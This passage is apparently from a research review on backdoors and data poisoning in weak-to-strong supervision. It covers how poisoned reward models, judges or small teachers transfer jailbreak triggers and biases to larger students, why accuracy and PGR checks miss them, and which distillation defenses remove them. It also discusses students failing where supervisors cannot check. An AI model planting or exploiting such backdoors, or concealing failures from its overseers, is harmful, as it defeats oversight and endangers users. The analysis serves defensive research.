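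The same thing could happen with a backdoor, since a mislabeled triggered request still produces a large error after the student has learned everything else. In the one-weight example, stopping after 500 steps at 0.5% exposure would leave the less confident student labeling triggered requests safe about 16% of the time, up from 2%. At 5% exposure, it would have learned the backdoor long before then. But a developer who doesn't know about the trigger would use the student's accuracy on ordinary inputs to decide when to stop, and that accuracy doesn't show that the student is about to learn the trigger.

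Developers can also use a loss that favors the student's own confident answers. With a GPT-2-level supervisor, Burns and colleagues raised GPT-4's typical PGR on language tasks from about half to nearly 80% this way. Let $q$ be the teacher's probability of "safe", and let $h$ be 1 if the student currently favors "safe" and 0 otherwise. If the student's own answer has weight $\alpha$, the combined loss trains it towards

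$$(1-\alpha)\,q+\alpha\,h.$$

Suppose the student classifies a triggered request as harmful and the poisoned teacher gives "safe" a probability of 95%. With $\alpha=0.5$, the target for "safe" is 47.5%, so the student never switches to "safe". With $\alpha=0.25$, the target is 71%, so the student eventually switches, $h$ becomes 1, and the target rises to 96%. The loss then reinforces the poisoned answer as strongly as it had reinforced the correct one. For the same reason, a student that learns the backdoor before the loss starts to give weight to the student's own answers would become more confident in the backdoor.

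Xu and colleagues propose another loss, reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the student's and teacher's probabilities in the usual formula. For two labels, if the student's probability of "safe" is $p$, the strength of the push towards "safe" is

$$p(1-p)\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

At $p=0.02$ and $q=0.95$ this is about 0.06, compared with 0.93 for ordinary cross-entropy. As with the reverse KL divergence, a confident student would therefore learn the planted rule more slowly. But the loss is lowest when the student is completely certain of whichever label the teacher prefers, so with enough training the student could become more certain than the teacher. On one set of helpfulness judgments, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student of a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher reached 66.0% accuracy with cross-entropy, 67.5% with reverse cross-entropy, and 69.2% with reverse cross-entropy on only the teacher's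 least confident labels. The last method would probably give little protection against a backdoor, because a poisoned teacher is usually confident when the trigger is present.

### How a good PGR can hide a backdoor

Suppose the small screening model is 80% accurate, the large model trained on its labels is 90% accurate, and the same large model trained on correct labels is 95% accurate. The PGR is

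$$\frac{90-80}{95-80}=0.67.$$

If the test set contains no triggered requests, these accuracies are the same whether the student's ASR is 0% or 100%. The next table also shows what happens when 2% of the test requests contain the trigger, assuming that all of these are harmful, the poisoned teacher labels every one safe, and the fully supervised model is still 95% accurate.

| Triggered share of test set | Student's ASR | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | PGR |
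|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 0.67 |
| 0% | 100% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 0.67 |
| 2% | 0% | 78.4% | 90.2% | 0.71 |
| 2% | 100% | 78.4% | 88.2% | 0.59 |

The backdoor lowers the student's accuracy by only two percentage points, even when the test set includes triggered requests. With 1,000 test requests, the standard error of that accuracy is about one point. A PGR of 0.59 would also look normal compared with the results of Burns and colleagues. To see the problem, the developer would have to score the triggered requests separately, which requires knowing the trigger.

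### What research on misleading shortcuts adds

A trigger can predict a label without being the reason for it, just as a pasture in the background can predict the label "cow". To study how such shortcuts affect students, Liu and colleagues divided the data into a majority group, where the background fits the label, and a minority group, where it doesn't. The share of minority examples can differ between the teacher's training data ($\eta_\ell$), the data it labels for the student ($\eta_u$) and the test data ($\eta_t$).

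In their mathematical model, both teacher and student can represent the right answer, but the teacher mixes information about the object with information about the background. The student represents the background more simply and separates the two better. Their results are easiest to read when the two models represent the background in completely different ways and the student has plenty of data. The expected errors then approach

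$$R_T=\sigma^2\gamma\left[k+(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2m\right],\qquad R_S=\sigma^2\gamma\left[1+(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2m\right].$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the teacher's training labels, $\gamma$ is the number of relevant features per labeled example, $k$ measures how complicated the teacher's representation of the background is, and $m$ measures how clearly that representation separates the groups.

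With $k=3$, $m=30$, a balanced test set and 40% minority examples in the teacher's data, the teacher's bracket is 3.3. If the student's data also has 40% minority examples, the student's bracket is 1, so it clearly beats the teacher. If the student's data has only 10%, the student's bracket is 3.7 and the gain disappears. More data from the same mixture would not restore it. The student's advantage generally shrinks as the two minority shares move apart.

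Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in four image datasets, using pretrained vision models and training only the final layer. Making the student's data more balanced increased its gains when the teacher had learned from balanced data, but reduced them when the teacher had learned from heavily unbalanced data. A biased teacher is most likely to mislabel minority examples, so adding more of them also adds more wrong labels, even though balanced data usually helps against shortcuts. Adding triggered prompts to a poisoned teacher's transfer data should have a similar effect.

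Their remedy is to train the student as usual, select the examples on which it is most confident, and retrain it on those with a loss that is more tolerant of wrong labels:

$$L=\frac{1-p^{\,s}}{s}.$$

Here $p$ is the student's probability for the teacher's label and $s$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^s$. With $s=0.7$, a label to which the student gives a probability of 2% has about 6% of its usual influence. The paper reports that average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and minority share. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the four datasets. On one set of bird photographs, accuracy on the worst-performing group improved by 21.1%.

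This remedy might remove triggered examples while the student's confidence on them is still low. But the selection happens after the student has trained on all the teacher's labels. If the student has learned the backdoor by then, its confidence on those examples may be high, and retraining would keep them at nearly full weight.

The analogy with a backdoor is also limited, because a developer who suspects that a classifier relies on pasture can test it on cows standing on sand, but can't build the same test for an unknown trigger phrase. The mathematical model differs from poisoning more fundamentally. Its teacher makes mistakes because its training labels are noisy and limited in number, so both errors fall to zero when $\sigma^2$ is zero, and better data would correct the teacher. A poisoned teacher has learned the wrong answer from labels that may contain no random noise.

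### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

A company might try to avoid the problem by comparing several small models and choosing the most accurate. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, argue that this can be the wrong test, because the student doesn't inherit all of a supervisor's errors equally. They study students that learn linearly from the supervisor's outputs. In the main case, if $e$ is the supervisor's error and $Pe$ is the part that the student can represent, the student's mean squared error is

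$$R_S=A+\lVert Pe\rVert^2,$$

where $A$ is the error the student would have with correct labels. The supervisor's own error is $\lVert e\rVert^2$, which also includes the part that the student filters out.

A student inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent. Suppose one supervisor has an error of 0.20, of which the student can represent 0.02, and another has an error of 0.06, of which the student can represent 0.05 (these numbers are invented). The first is the better teacher, even though it is much less accurate. A backdoor is likely to be inherited if the student can easily represent the trigger. In one set of simulated supervisors, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70 when the errors were random and 0.34 when they were structured.

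No amount of unlabeled data can reveal which supervisor is better. If the correct answers change by some amount and every supervisor's error changes by the opposite amount, the supervisors' outputs stay the same. Li and Cai construct two cases with the same supervisor outputs, but the best mixture gives the first of the two supervisors a weight of 5/8 in one case and 3/8 in the other. Agreement between supervisors doesn't show that they are right either, since they may share the same error. Several small models fine-tuned from one poisoned model could agree perfectly about a triggered request and all be wrong.

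Correct labels can settle the choice, and it may not take many. For $m$ supervisors and $n$ correct labels, the expected extra error from choosing an imperfect mixture is at most

$$\frac{v^2(m-1)}{n},$$

where $v^2$ bounds the average squared size of the labels. The cost therefore depends on the number of supervisors and not on the size of the student. But this bound concerns average error, and a random sample can miss rare inputs altogether. If one request in 1,000 contains the trigger, the probability that 1,000 randomly chosen requests include none is

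$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx37\%.$$

With 3,000 requests, it is still about 5%. If ordinary users never write the phrase, no random sample of their requests will contain it.

The theory assumes squared error and a linear student, and the experiments use only simulated data. Neither shows how often accuracy misleads developers choosing between real language models. The practical advice still seems sound, since the most direct way to compare supervisors is to train a student on each and test the students.

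### Do larger models resist poison better?

Most of the evidence suggests that larger models learn from a few bad examples rather than ignore them, even though they know more. Bowen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets in which up to 2% of the examples were poisoned. The poisoned examples taught behaviors such as answering harmful questions, or writing insecure code under a particular condition (a backdoor). Larger models generally learned the harmful behavior faster from the same share of poisoned examples, except in the Gemma 2 family, where larger models were less susceptible.

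Results from Souly and colleagues also suggest that size gives little protection. Their backdoor made models write gibberish after a trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to install it at every size up to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In these experiments, larger models were about as susceptible as smaller ones to a given number of poisoned documents, and far more susceptible to a given share of the training data.

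Bowen and colleagues kept the share of poison fixed and compared how quickly different models learned from it, while Souly and colleagues asked how many poisoned documents it took to poison a model as its training data grew. Neither study used a weak teacher, so the results apply most directly to a strong student whose transfer data already contains triggered examples with the attacker's labels. They provide little evidence about backdoors that transfer through data without the trigger.

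The one-weight example suggests why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. At 0.5% exposure the student became undecided after about 1,000 steps, and at 5% after about 100, so it had seen the same number of triggered examples each time. Clean examples didn't offset the poisoned ones because none of them contained the trigger. In practice, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and any clean examples that contain the trigger would affect the result.

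This makes large transfer datasets riskier for weak supervision than the trigger's low frequency suggests. A trigger phrase that appears in one of every 2,000 requests would occur about five times in a dataset of 10,000 requests, probably too few for the student to learn the backdoor. In a million requests it would occur about 500 times, and a poisoned teacher would label most of those the way the attacker intended.

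## What does a compromised supervisor do to a student's safety?

A poisoned supervisor can teach a student to answer harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or promote a product, but researchers have rarely tested this with a student larger than its supervisor. In the clearest case involving refusals, a 7-billion-parameter reward model passed a jailbreak backdoor to a 13-billion-parameter chatbot, which required poisoning about 5% of the data. An unpoisoned weak supervisor can also make a student less safe, so the effects of a poisoned supervisor should be compared with those of an unpoisoned one.

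### What an honest weak supervisor passes on

In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a 14-million-parameter Pythia model to supervise a 410-million-parameter one and measured four properties. For fairness, they had the models predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and compared how often the models predicted this for men and women. They tested robustness to shifted inputs with film-review sentences rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English. They tested robustness to adversarial inputs with sentences altered to fool a classifier. For privacy, they gave each model the beginning of an email from its training data and measured how often it reproduced the rest.

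They trained the models in three ways: with no safeguard, with a safeguard only in the supervisor's training, and with a safeguard in both models' training. The fairness safeguard was a penalty on predictions that varied with sex, and the privacy safeguard was noise added during training. The table shows where the student did better than its supervisor but worse than the same large model trained on correct labels.

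| Safeguard in training | Fairness | Shifted inputs | Adversarial inputs | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A student can benefit from a safeguarded supervisor without surpassing it. With the safeguard, the supervisor's accuracy on adversarial inputs rose from 71% to 78%. The student also improved, but not enough to surpass the improved supervisor. Making the supervisor fairer also made the student fairer, but not fairer than the supervisor. On shifted inputs, the student did surpass its safeguarded supervisor, with 75% accuracy compared to 72%.

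The privacy safeguard, by contrast, barely carried over to the student. It cut the share of emails the supervisor reproduced from 18% to 14%, but the student's share only fell from 45% to 44%. Adding the safeguard to the student's training as well lowered the student's share to 26%. The student had memorized emails from its own training data, which the supervisor's safeguard did not cover, and larger models tend to memorize more. A safeguard or backdoor in the supervisor can reach the student only if it affects the supervisor's outputs.

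The patterns mostly held for students with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but the researchers did not test privacy at that size. With a 70-million-parameter supervisor, the gain on adversarial inputs disappeared even when both models had the safeguard.

These results don't suggest that a strong student would resist a backdoor. An adversarial input is meant to make a model answer wrongly without changing the correct label. A poisoned supervisor changes the labels the student trains on, so a student that follows them closely will learn the planted rule.

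### Does a poisoned reward model reach the chatbot?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot is trained with a reward model that learned from people's comparisons of replies. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious annotator who adds a trigger to some prompts and marks the more harmful reply as the better one.

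The reward models were trained from the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2. The next table shows how often each model scored the safer reply higher when the prompt contained the trigger.

| Share of preference data poisoned | 7B reward model | 13B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

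About 212 poisoned conversations were enough to make either model prefer the harmful reply more than half the time. Accuracy without the trigger stayed between 74% and 77%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

The chatbots were much harder to poison than the reward models. Rando and Tramèr used the 7-billion-parameter reward models to train chatbots with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and at both sizes the jailbreak generally emerged only when they had poisoned 5% of the data. At 3%, the reward model had the backdoor but the chatbot generally did not. The exceptions were when they trained the chatbot for two passes instead of one, or when they poisoned only conversations about murder, in which case the backdoor worked mainly on that topic.

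The 13-billion-parameter chatbot was larger than its supervisor, but its own training data also contained the trigger. It was first trained on the poisoned preferred replies, and reinforcement learning then reused the poisoned prompts. Rando and Tramèr report that the attack also works without poison in the first stage, and that training the chatbot to imitate the replies alone did not create a jailbreak that worked on new topics.

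A reward model can prefer the harmful reply without making the chatbot write it, because the chatbot's training depends on the size of that preference. RLHF usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)]-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $\pi$ is the chatbot, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If the chatbot can only comply or refuse, the best solution satisfies

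$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{comply})}{\pi(\text{refuse})}=\log\frac{\pi_0(\text{comply})}{\pi_0(\text{refuse})}+\frac{r(\text{comply})-r(\text{refuse})}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model complies 2% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the reward model scores compliance 0.1 higher than refusal, the trained chatbot will comply about 5% of the time; if the difference is 0.6, it will comply about 89% of the time. Both reward models rank the replies in the wrong order, so they would look equally compromised in the accuracy table. Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model became more confident in its wrong rankings as they poisoned more data. They also suggest that extra triggered prompts help because they give the chatbot more chances to try a harmful reply and receive a high reward.

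They measured harm by the average score that a clean reward model gave to replies to 224 prompts, so their results can't be converted into an attack success rate (ASR). The 5% figure also doesn't transfer directly to a company that uses an AI judge, because a malicious annotator contributes only part of the data, while a single AI judge might label all of it. The poisoned share would then depend on how many prompts contain the trigger.

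### Learning to prefer a reply without learning to write it

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so the backdoor has one less stage to get through. However, a model that learns to prefer the attacker's reply still does not always write it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested DPO with 10% poisoned pairs on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a Qwen model. The share of poisoned training pairs on which the model preferred the attacker's reply rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen. The attack success rate on new prompts also rose but remained limited.

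The paper suggests that this is because DPO trains a relative preference. For a preferred reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}\right]\right).$$

Suppose a poisoned label marks the harmful reply as the preferred one. During training, the log-probability of the harmful reply falls from −40 to −45, and that of the safe reply falls from −30 to −50. The loss improves and the model now ranks the harmful reply above the safe one, but it is about 150 times less likely than before to write that exact harmful reply. The lost probability goes to other replies, which may or may not be harmful.

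The risk also remains when an automatic check replaces the judge. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's answers, for example by checking the solution to a mathematics problem. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned training data was enough to make a model ignore its safety training when the trigger appeared. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) studies an attacker who controls the reference answers used for scoring. The backdoor ends up in a set of written instructions that the system keeps revising. The model's weights never change, so retraining the model would not remove the backdoor.

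Training a student with a reward that hasn't been tampered with can still leave a backdoor intact. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) trained a backdoored tool-using model on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. Its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 44.6%, while the backdoor's attack success rate stayed at 99.7%. Because the clean tasks never triggered the backdoor, the reward didn't penalize it.

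### When the judge is a language model

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a model much like the small one that screens requests in the running example. They poisoned 10% of the training data of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. With the trigger, the share of unsafe prompts it called safe rose from 45.0% to 82.9%, while its accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 92.7%. The rate was already high before poisoning, so the backdoor accounts for about 38 percentage points of the final figure.

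Tong and colleagues also poisoned a judge, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that scores replies from 1 to 5. It scored replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained to always include the trigger. An attacker with full control over the poisoned examples raised the average score from 1.5 to 4.9, although GPT-4o-mini gave the Llama model's replies an average of 1.6. When the attacker could change texts and labels but not choose which examples to poison, the average rose only to about 3.0. With full control, poisoning 1% of the data was enough to make the judge give the top score 81% of the time.

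The experiments did not include training another model on these judges' verdicts, so they show that someone can corrupt a judge but not that the damage would spread to a student. The location of the trigger would probably matter. If the judge reacts to a trigger in the user's request, a student could learn an ordinary backdoor. If it rewards a trigger in the reply, the student would learn to write the trigger in all its replies, which a developer might notice. The student might never discover a rare trigger word on its own, but it could easily drift into a writing style that the judge rewards.

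Other experiments did train students on a biased judge's verdicts. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the student and a copy of it as the judge, with a system prompt telling the judge to love a particular animal. The student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The sequence whose likelihood rose most under the judge's system prompt was labeled preferred, and the one whose likelihood rose least was labeled rejected. Training on these pairs increased the student's preference for the animal, and reversing the labels decreased it. For cats, the difference between normal and reversed labels was about eleven times larger with direct preference optimization (DPO) than with training the student to imitate the preferred sequences.

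The judge can send up to 4.3 bits per comparison, rather than the one bit the paper describes. This is because it also chooses which two of the five sequences the student sees, which gives 20 possible ordered pairs. That is still very little information compared with the text a teacher could write.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed even the choice of pairs. Their students, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote eight lists of numbers or invented words for each prompt, and the judge's only influence was a score for each list. The score was the list's likelihood under a judge with a favorite animal. Training then standardized the scores within each group of eight,

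$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Let $k_i$ be how much making list $i$ more likely would also increase the student's preference for the animal. To a first approximation, one training step changes that preference in proportion to $\sum_i A_i k_i$. The judge therefore passes on its preference only if it gives high scores to lists that happen to push this particular student in the right direction.

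When the judge was a copy of the student's starting model, Kim and Choi detected transfer in 17 of 48 experiments. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in four of the Llama experiments with a clear shift, the student's answers hardly changed. The researchers detected no transfer from judges in the other model family, although those judges also scored lists differently depending on their favorite animal. Each student's base model judged the other student, so these tests included a 1-billion-parameter Llama judging the larger Qwen model.

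The paper also reports that a judge's preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers showed up in its students' answers. This is closer to a safety failure than a favorite animal is. But the animal experiments suggest that a small judge from another family would not easily pass on a preference that doesn't affect the meaning of its scores. Transfer is easier when the preference does affect their meaning, because openly rewarding rude answers pushes any student toward rudeness.

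Selecting existing comparisons can have wider effects. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* selected subsets of a public preference dataset that were statistically associated with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or misalignment. Training on these subsets with DPO increased the intended trait in every student model tested, compared with training on random subsets. A compromised supervisor could therefore do harm just by filtering data, without writing or relabeling any of it.

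### Which unsafe behaviors have crossed from small to large?

The evidence for larger students varies with the target behavior. The table gives the closest test of each, including results from earlier sections.

| Target behavior | Supervisor → larger student | Trigger in student's data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 7B reward model → 13B chatbot (Rando and Tramèr) | Yes | Backdoor emerged at 5% poison |
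| Refusing harmless requests | Not tested | – | Transferred to students of equal or smaller size |
| Favoring a person or belief | Gemma 3 12B → Qwen3 14B (Draganov and colleagues) | No trigger used | Named Reagan in 96% of answers, Catholicism in 12% |
| Giving the wrong label | BERT → Llama 13B (FAKD) | Yes | ASR of 97% to 99%, or about 2% with clean student data |

The percentages don't show which behavior spreads most easily, because the experiments used different triggers, channels and tests. Gemma and Qwen were also nearly the same size, so only the FAKD experiment involved a large size difference between supervisor and student.

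Safety training is an unusually good opportunity to spread a jailbreak backdoor because it deliberately uses harmful requests, while harmless prompts rarely give a teacher the chance to comply with one. Rando and Tramèr point out that the poison is also hard to find, because harmful prompts and replies are normal in such a dataset.

The behaviors also do different kinds of damage. Only someone who knows the trigger can deliberately use a hidden jailbreak, but the harm may fall on other people. Unwanted refusals make the chatbot less useful, and users are likely to complain about them. Biased content can reach many users without their noticing. An overall safety score could miss all three, for example by counting an unwanted refusal as a safe answer.

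### When the student fails where its supervisor can't check

A strong student can also become less safe under a supervisor that hasn't been compromised. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies "weak-to-strong deception", in which students behave well on examples within their supervisor's knowledge but badly on examples outside it.

Their models learned to pick the more harmless of two replies. The supervisors included versions of GPT-2, and the students ranged up to OPT-6.7B and Mistral-7B, with further tests on Llama 3 70B. The researchers counted a model as knowing an example if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right reply a probability of at least 75%. They then trained each student twice on the weak supervisor's labels, once normally and once with a conflicting goal. The conflicting goal was either a direct reward for harmful choices or additional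 training on helpfulness. The deception score is

$$DS=\frac{\text{new mistakes on examples known only to the strong model}}{\text{all new mistakes}},$$

where a new mistake is an example that the student got right without the conflicting goal and wrong with it. On the reward-modeling task, scores were around or above 0.2 and sometimes exceeded 0.5. They rose as the gap in ability between supervisor and student widened.

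This failure differs from an inherited backdoor, in which the student copies its supervisor's wrong answers. In Yang and colleagues' study, the supervisors had no backdoor, and the student's new mistakes came from adding another goal. But a supervisor may be unable to detect either failure. Suppose the company divides its requests into three groups, with these invented accuracies.

| Requests | Safe student | Student with inherited backdoor | Student that fails beyond its supervisor's knowledge |
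|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor can judge them | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Too hard for the supervisor | 90% | 90% | 55% |
| Contain the trigger | 95% | 5% | 95% |

If the small model can only grade the first group and nobody knows about the trigger, all three students score 95%. Expert reviewers could expose the third student by grading its answers to difficult requests, but they would miss the second student's backdoor unless those requests happened to contain the trigger.

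The word "deception" suggests that the student recognizes what its supervisor doesn't know and exploits it. The experiments don't establish this, and one of them has a simpler explanation. In the reward-modeling test with direct rewards for harm, the extra loss applied only when the student favored the harmful reply. Let $q$ be the supervisor's probability for the safe reply, $p$ the student's, and $\alpha$ the weight of the extra loss. While $p$ is below 0.5, the loss is

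$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)-\alpha\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=q/(1+\alpha)$. Yang and colleagues set $\alpha=0.5$, so this value is below 0.5 whenever $q$ is below 0.75. A student that starts on the wrong side will therefore stay there if the supervisor's confidence is below 75%, and will move to the right side if it is higher. That is the same threshold the researchers used to define what the supervisor knows. The loss itself steers mistakes towards examples the supervisor doesn't know, even if the student has no idea what its supervisor knows.

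This calculation doesn't cover the helpfulness experiments or those in which students saw only the supervisor's choices, not its probabilities, but a similar explanation could apply. A student will probably be less certain where its supervisor's labels were unreliable. If the student gives the safe reply a probability of 95% on one example and 60% on another, and the new goal lowers the log-odds of both by 1, the probabilities fall to about 87% and 36%, so only the second example becomes a mistake.

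Yang and colleagues found that the deception score grew faster than the share of examples known only to the strong model, so the size of that group doesn't fully explain the trend. Training only on the supervisor's correct, confident labels did not help. But that filter removes direct training on the examples the supervisor finds hard, so the student may remain uncertain about them. The pattern also appeared without any conflicting goal, and the researchers acknowledge that it could simply reflect the supervisor's wrong labels. They ran each experiment once.

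Using the weak model to supervise an intermediate model, which then supervised the strong one, reduced the deception score somewhat. This would fit either explanation, because the intermediate model knows more of the examples and should label them better. Either way, a weak supervisor's approval is poor evidence of how a student behaves on cases the supervisor can't judge.

### Can earlier safety training limit the damage?

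A safety-trained student starts with a lower compliance rate, before the compromised supervisor has any influence. When the student trains on labels, this lower rate mainly delays the backdoor. In RLHF, the protection could last because the penalty for moving away from the starting model never disappears. The next table applies the earlier equation to chatbots with different starting compliance rates. The columns give the judge's extra reward for compliance divided by $\beta$.

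| Compliance before training | Extra reward of 2 | Extra reward of 6 | Extra reward of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 98% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 7% | 80% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 29% | 96% |

Good safety training protects substantially against a judge with a mild preference for harmful replies, but very little against one with a strong preference. The calculation assumes that the starting model is safe when the trigger appears and that training finds the best solution. In practice, training may stop before reaching that solution, and a model that never produces a harmful reply during training would never receive the extra reward for one.

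A strong student could also use its existing knowledge to reject bad labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses other datasets with correct labels to train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability exceeds 80%, the student trains on its own answer instead of the supervisor's. With GPT-2 supervising a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised accuracy on science questions from 77.9% to 83.3%. A student that correctly classified a triggered request as harmful might keep its own label in the same way.

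If the student did not claim to know the answer, the method would offer much less protection. It mixes the supervisor's label with the labels of similar examples but keeps 90% of the weight on the original, so a poisoned label of 100% "safe" would stay at least 90% "safe" even if every similar example were labeled "harmful". The researchers tested the method only on question answering, without poisoning or harmful requests.

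Safety training doesn't always protect a student. In De Muri and colleagues' experiments, one Llama 2 Chat student still learned the composite-trigger jailbreak from a teacher of the same size. Rando and Tramèr trained a 13-billion-parameter chatbot with a smaller reward model, but they started from a pretrained model that they had fine-tuned on partly poisoned conversations, so their result doesn't show how well an established safety-trained model would resist. Neither Pawelczyk and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues started from safety-trained chatbots.

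## What removes, blocks or reveals a transferred backdoor?

Distillation can remove a backdoor as well as spread one. In the experiments closest to weak supervision, a clean model with about 110 million parameters guided poisoned models with 7 or 8 billion. The larger models' attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 10% for the simplest trigger. Other methods change what the student learns during distillation or test the finished model, but researchers have tried these methods only on students no larger than their teachers.

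### Cleaning a model with its own copy

Neural attention distillation, a 2021 method for image classifiers, needs only the poisoned network and a small set of clean images. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the network on the clean images, which weakens the copy's backdoor. The copy then becomes the teacher for the original network. Training pushes each layer of the original network to respond to the same parts of an image as the matching layer of the teacher.

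In *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this on poisoned encoders, which are networks that turn images into features that other developers use to build classifiers. The defender had 5% of the original training images, all clean. The table gives averages over three classification tasks for the stronger of two attacks.

| Encoder | Accuracy | ASR |
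|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no defense | 75.9% | 99.2% |
| Fine-tuned copy (the teacher) | 68.0% | 21.6% |
| Student that started as the poisoned encoder | 69.5% | 27.5% |
| Student that started with random weights | 70.2% | 17.5% |
| Student first trained on the clean images | 68.8% | 15.3% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the backdoor removal. In the original method, the student starts as a copy of the poisoned encoder, and it ended with a higher attack success rate (ASR) than its teacher. Students that started without a backdoor had a lower ASR, even though their teacher still had part of one. This is encouraging for strong students, which normally start clean, but the teacher and student in these experiments had the same architecture.

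Some of the remaining ASR comes from correct classifications, because Han and colleagues counted every triggered image classified as the target, including images that really belonged to that class. A perfect classifier would therefore have an ASR of about 10% on a test set with ten equal classes. The paper's headline result, a fall from 80.87% to 27.51%, also seems to compare an average over both attacks with a figure for one. For the stronger attack alone, ASR fell from 99.17% to 27.50%.

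### A small clean teacher for a large poisoned student

Zhao and colleagues used a small model to clean a much larger one. Their method, W2SDefense, is close to FAKD with a clean teacher in place of the poisoned one. The defender fully fine-tunes a small model, usually BERT, on clean examples of the task. The poisoned large model then trains on the same examples with LoRA, to minimize

$$\ell=\alpha\,\ell_{ce}+\beta\,\ell_{kd}+\gamma\,\ell_{fa}.$$

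The cross-entropy loss $\ell_{ce}$ keeps the student accurate, and $\ell_{fa}$ matches its final hidden states to the teacher's, as in FAKD. The middle loss compares the two models' probabilities for each label $c$:

$$\ell_{kd}=T^2\sum_c P_t(c)\log\frac{P_t(c)}{P_s(c)}.$$

The researchers set the temperature $T$ to 2, and the factor $T^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients that this produces.

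The students were Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers planted each backdoor with 1,000 poisoned examples, then trained the student on clean data with or without the small teacher. Each cell below shows the three students' average ASR, first after clean LoRA training alone and then after W2SDefense.

| Attack | SST-2 | CR | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 97.5% → 5.2% | 95.4% → 5.8% | 93.4% → 7.7% |
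| InSent | 91.1% → 10.2% | 94.0% → 11.2% | 93.9% → 16.6% |
| SynAttack | 19.8% → 15.7% | 20.3% → 13.5% | 89.2% → 33.6% |

Both groups of students trained on the same clean examples, so the small teacher accounts for the difference. Average accuracy changed little, with results ranging from a loss of 1.9 percentage points to a gain of 0.6. The defense was weakest against the sentence-structure trigger on AG's News, where Vicuna's ASR was still 46.8%. On the other two tasks, that trigger already had little effect after clean LoRA training.

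The method also worked on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters, whose ASR fell to between 3% and 7%. When the teacher was a smaller model with the student's architecture, ASR fell from 95.62% to 0.19% on summarization and from 90.14% to 3.10% on math problems, where accuracy fell by about one point. The researchers did not test jailbreaks and measured only accuracy and ASR, so a student could still have responded to strings similar to the trigger.

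Matching the hidden states did most of the work. The next table shows the average ASR of the three students for InSent on SST-2.

| Losses used | ASR |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 91.1% |
| Cross-entropy and probability matching | 81.3% |
| Cross-entropy and feature matching | 14.6% |
| All three | 10.3% |

In FAKD, feature matching had almost no effect without logit matching. The difference from W2SDefense probably comes from the data. W2SDefense uses only clean text, on which the poisoned student and the clean teacher already give similar answers, so matching two probabilities changes little. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, which BERT and Llama organize differently, so matching it forces the student to rebuild the features from which it computes its answer. This may break the link between the trigger and the target label. W2SDefense did not test this explanation, but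 it used an unusually high LoRA rank of 512 and found that the defense worked better as the rank increased. That is consistent with the explanation, because a higher rank lets the student change more.

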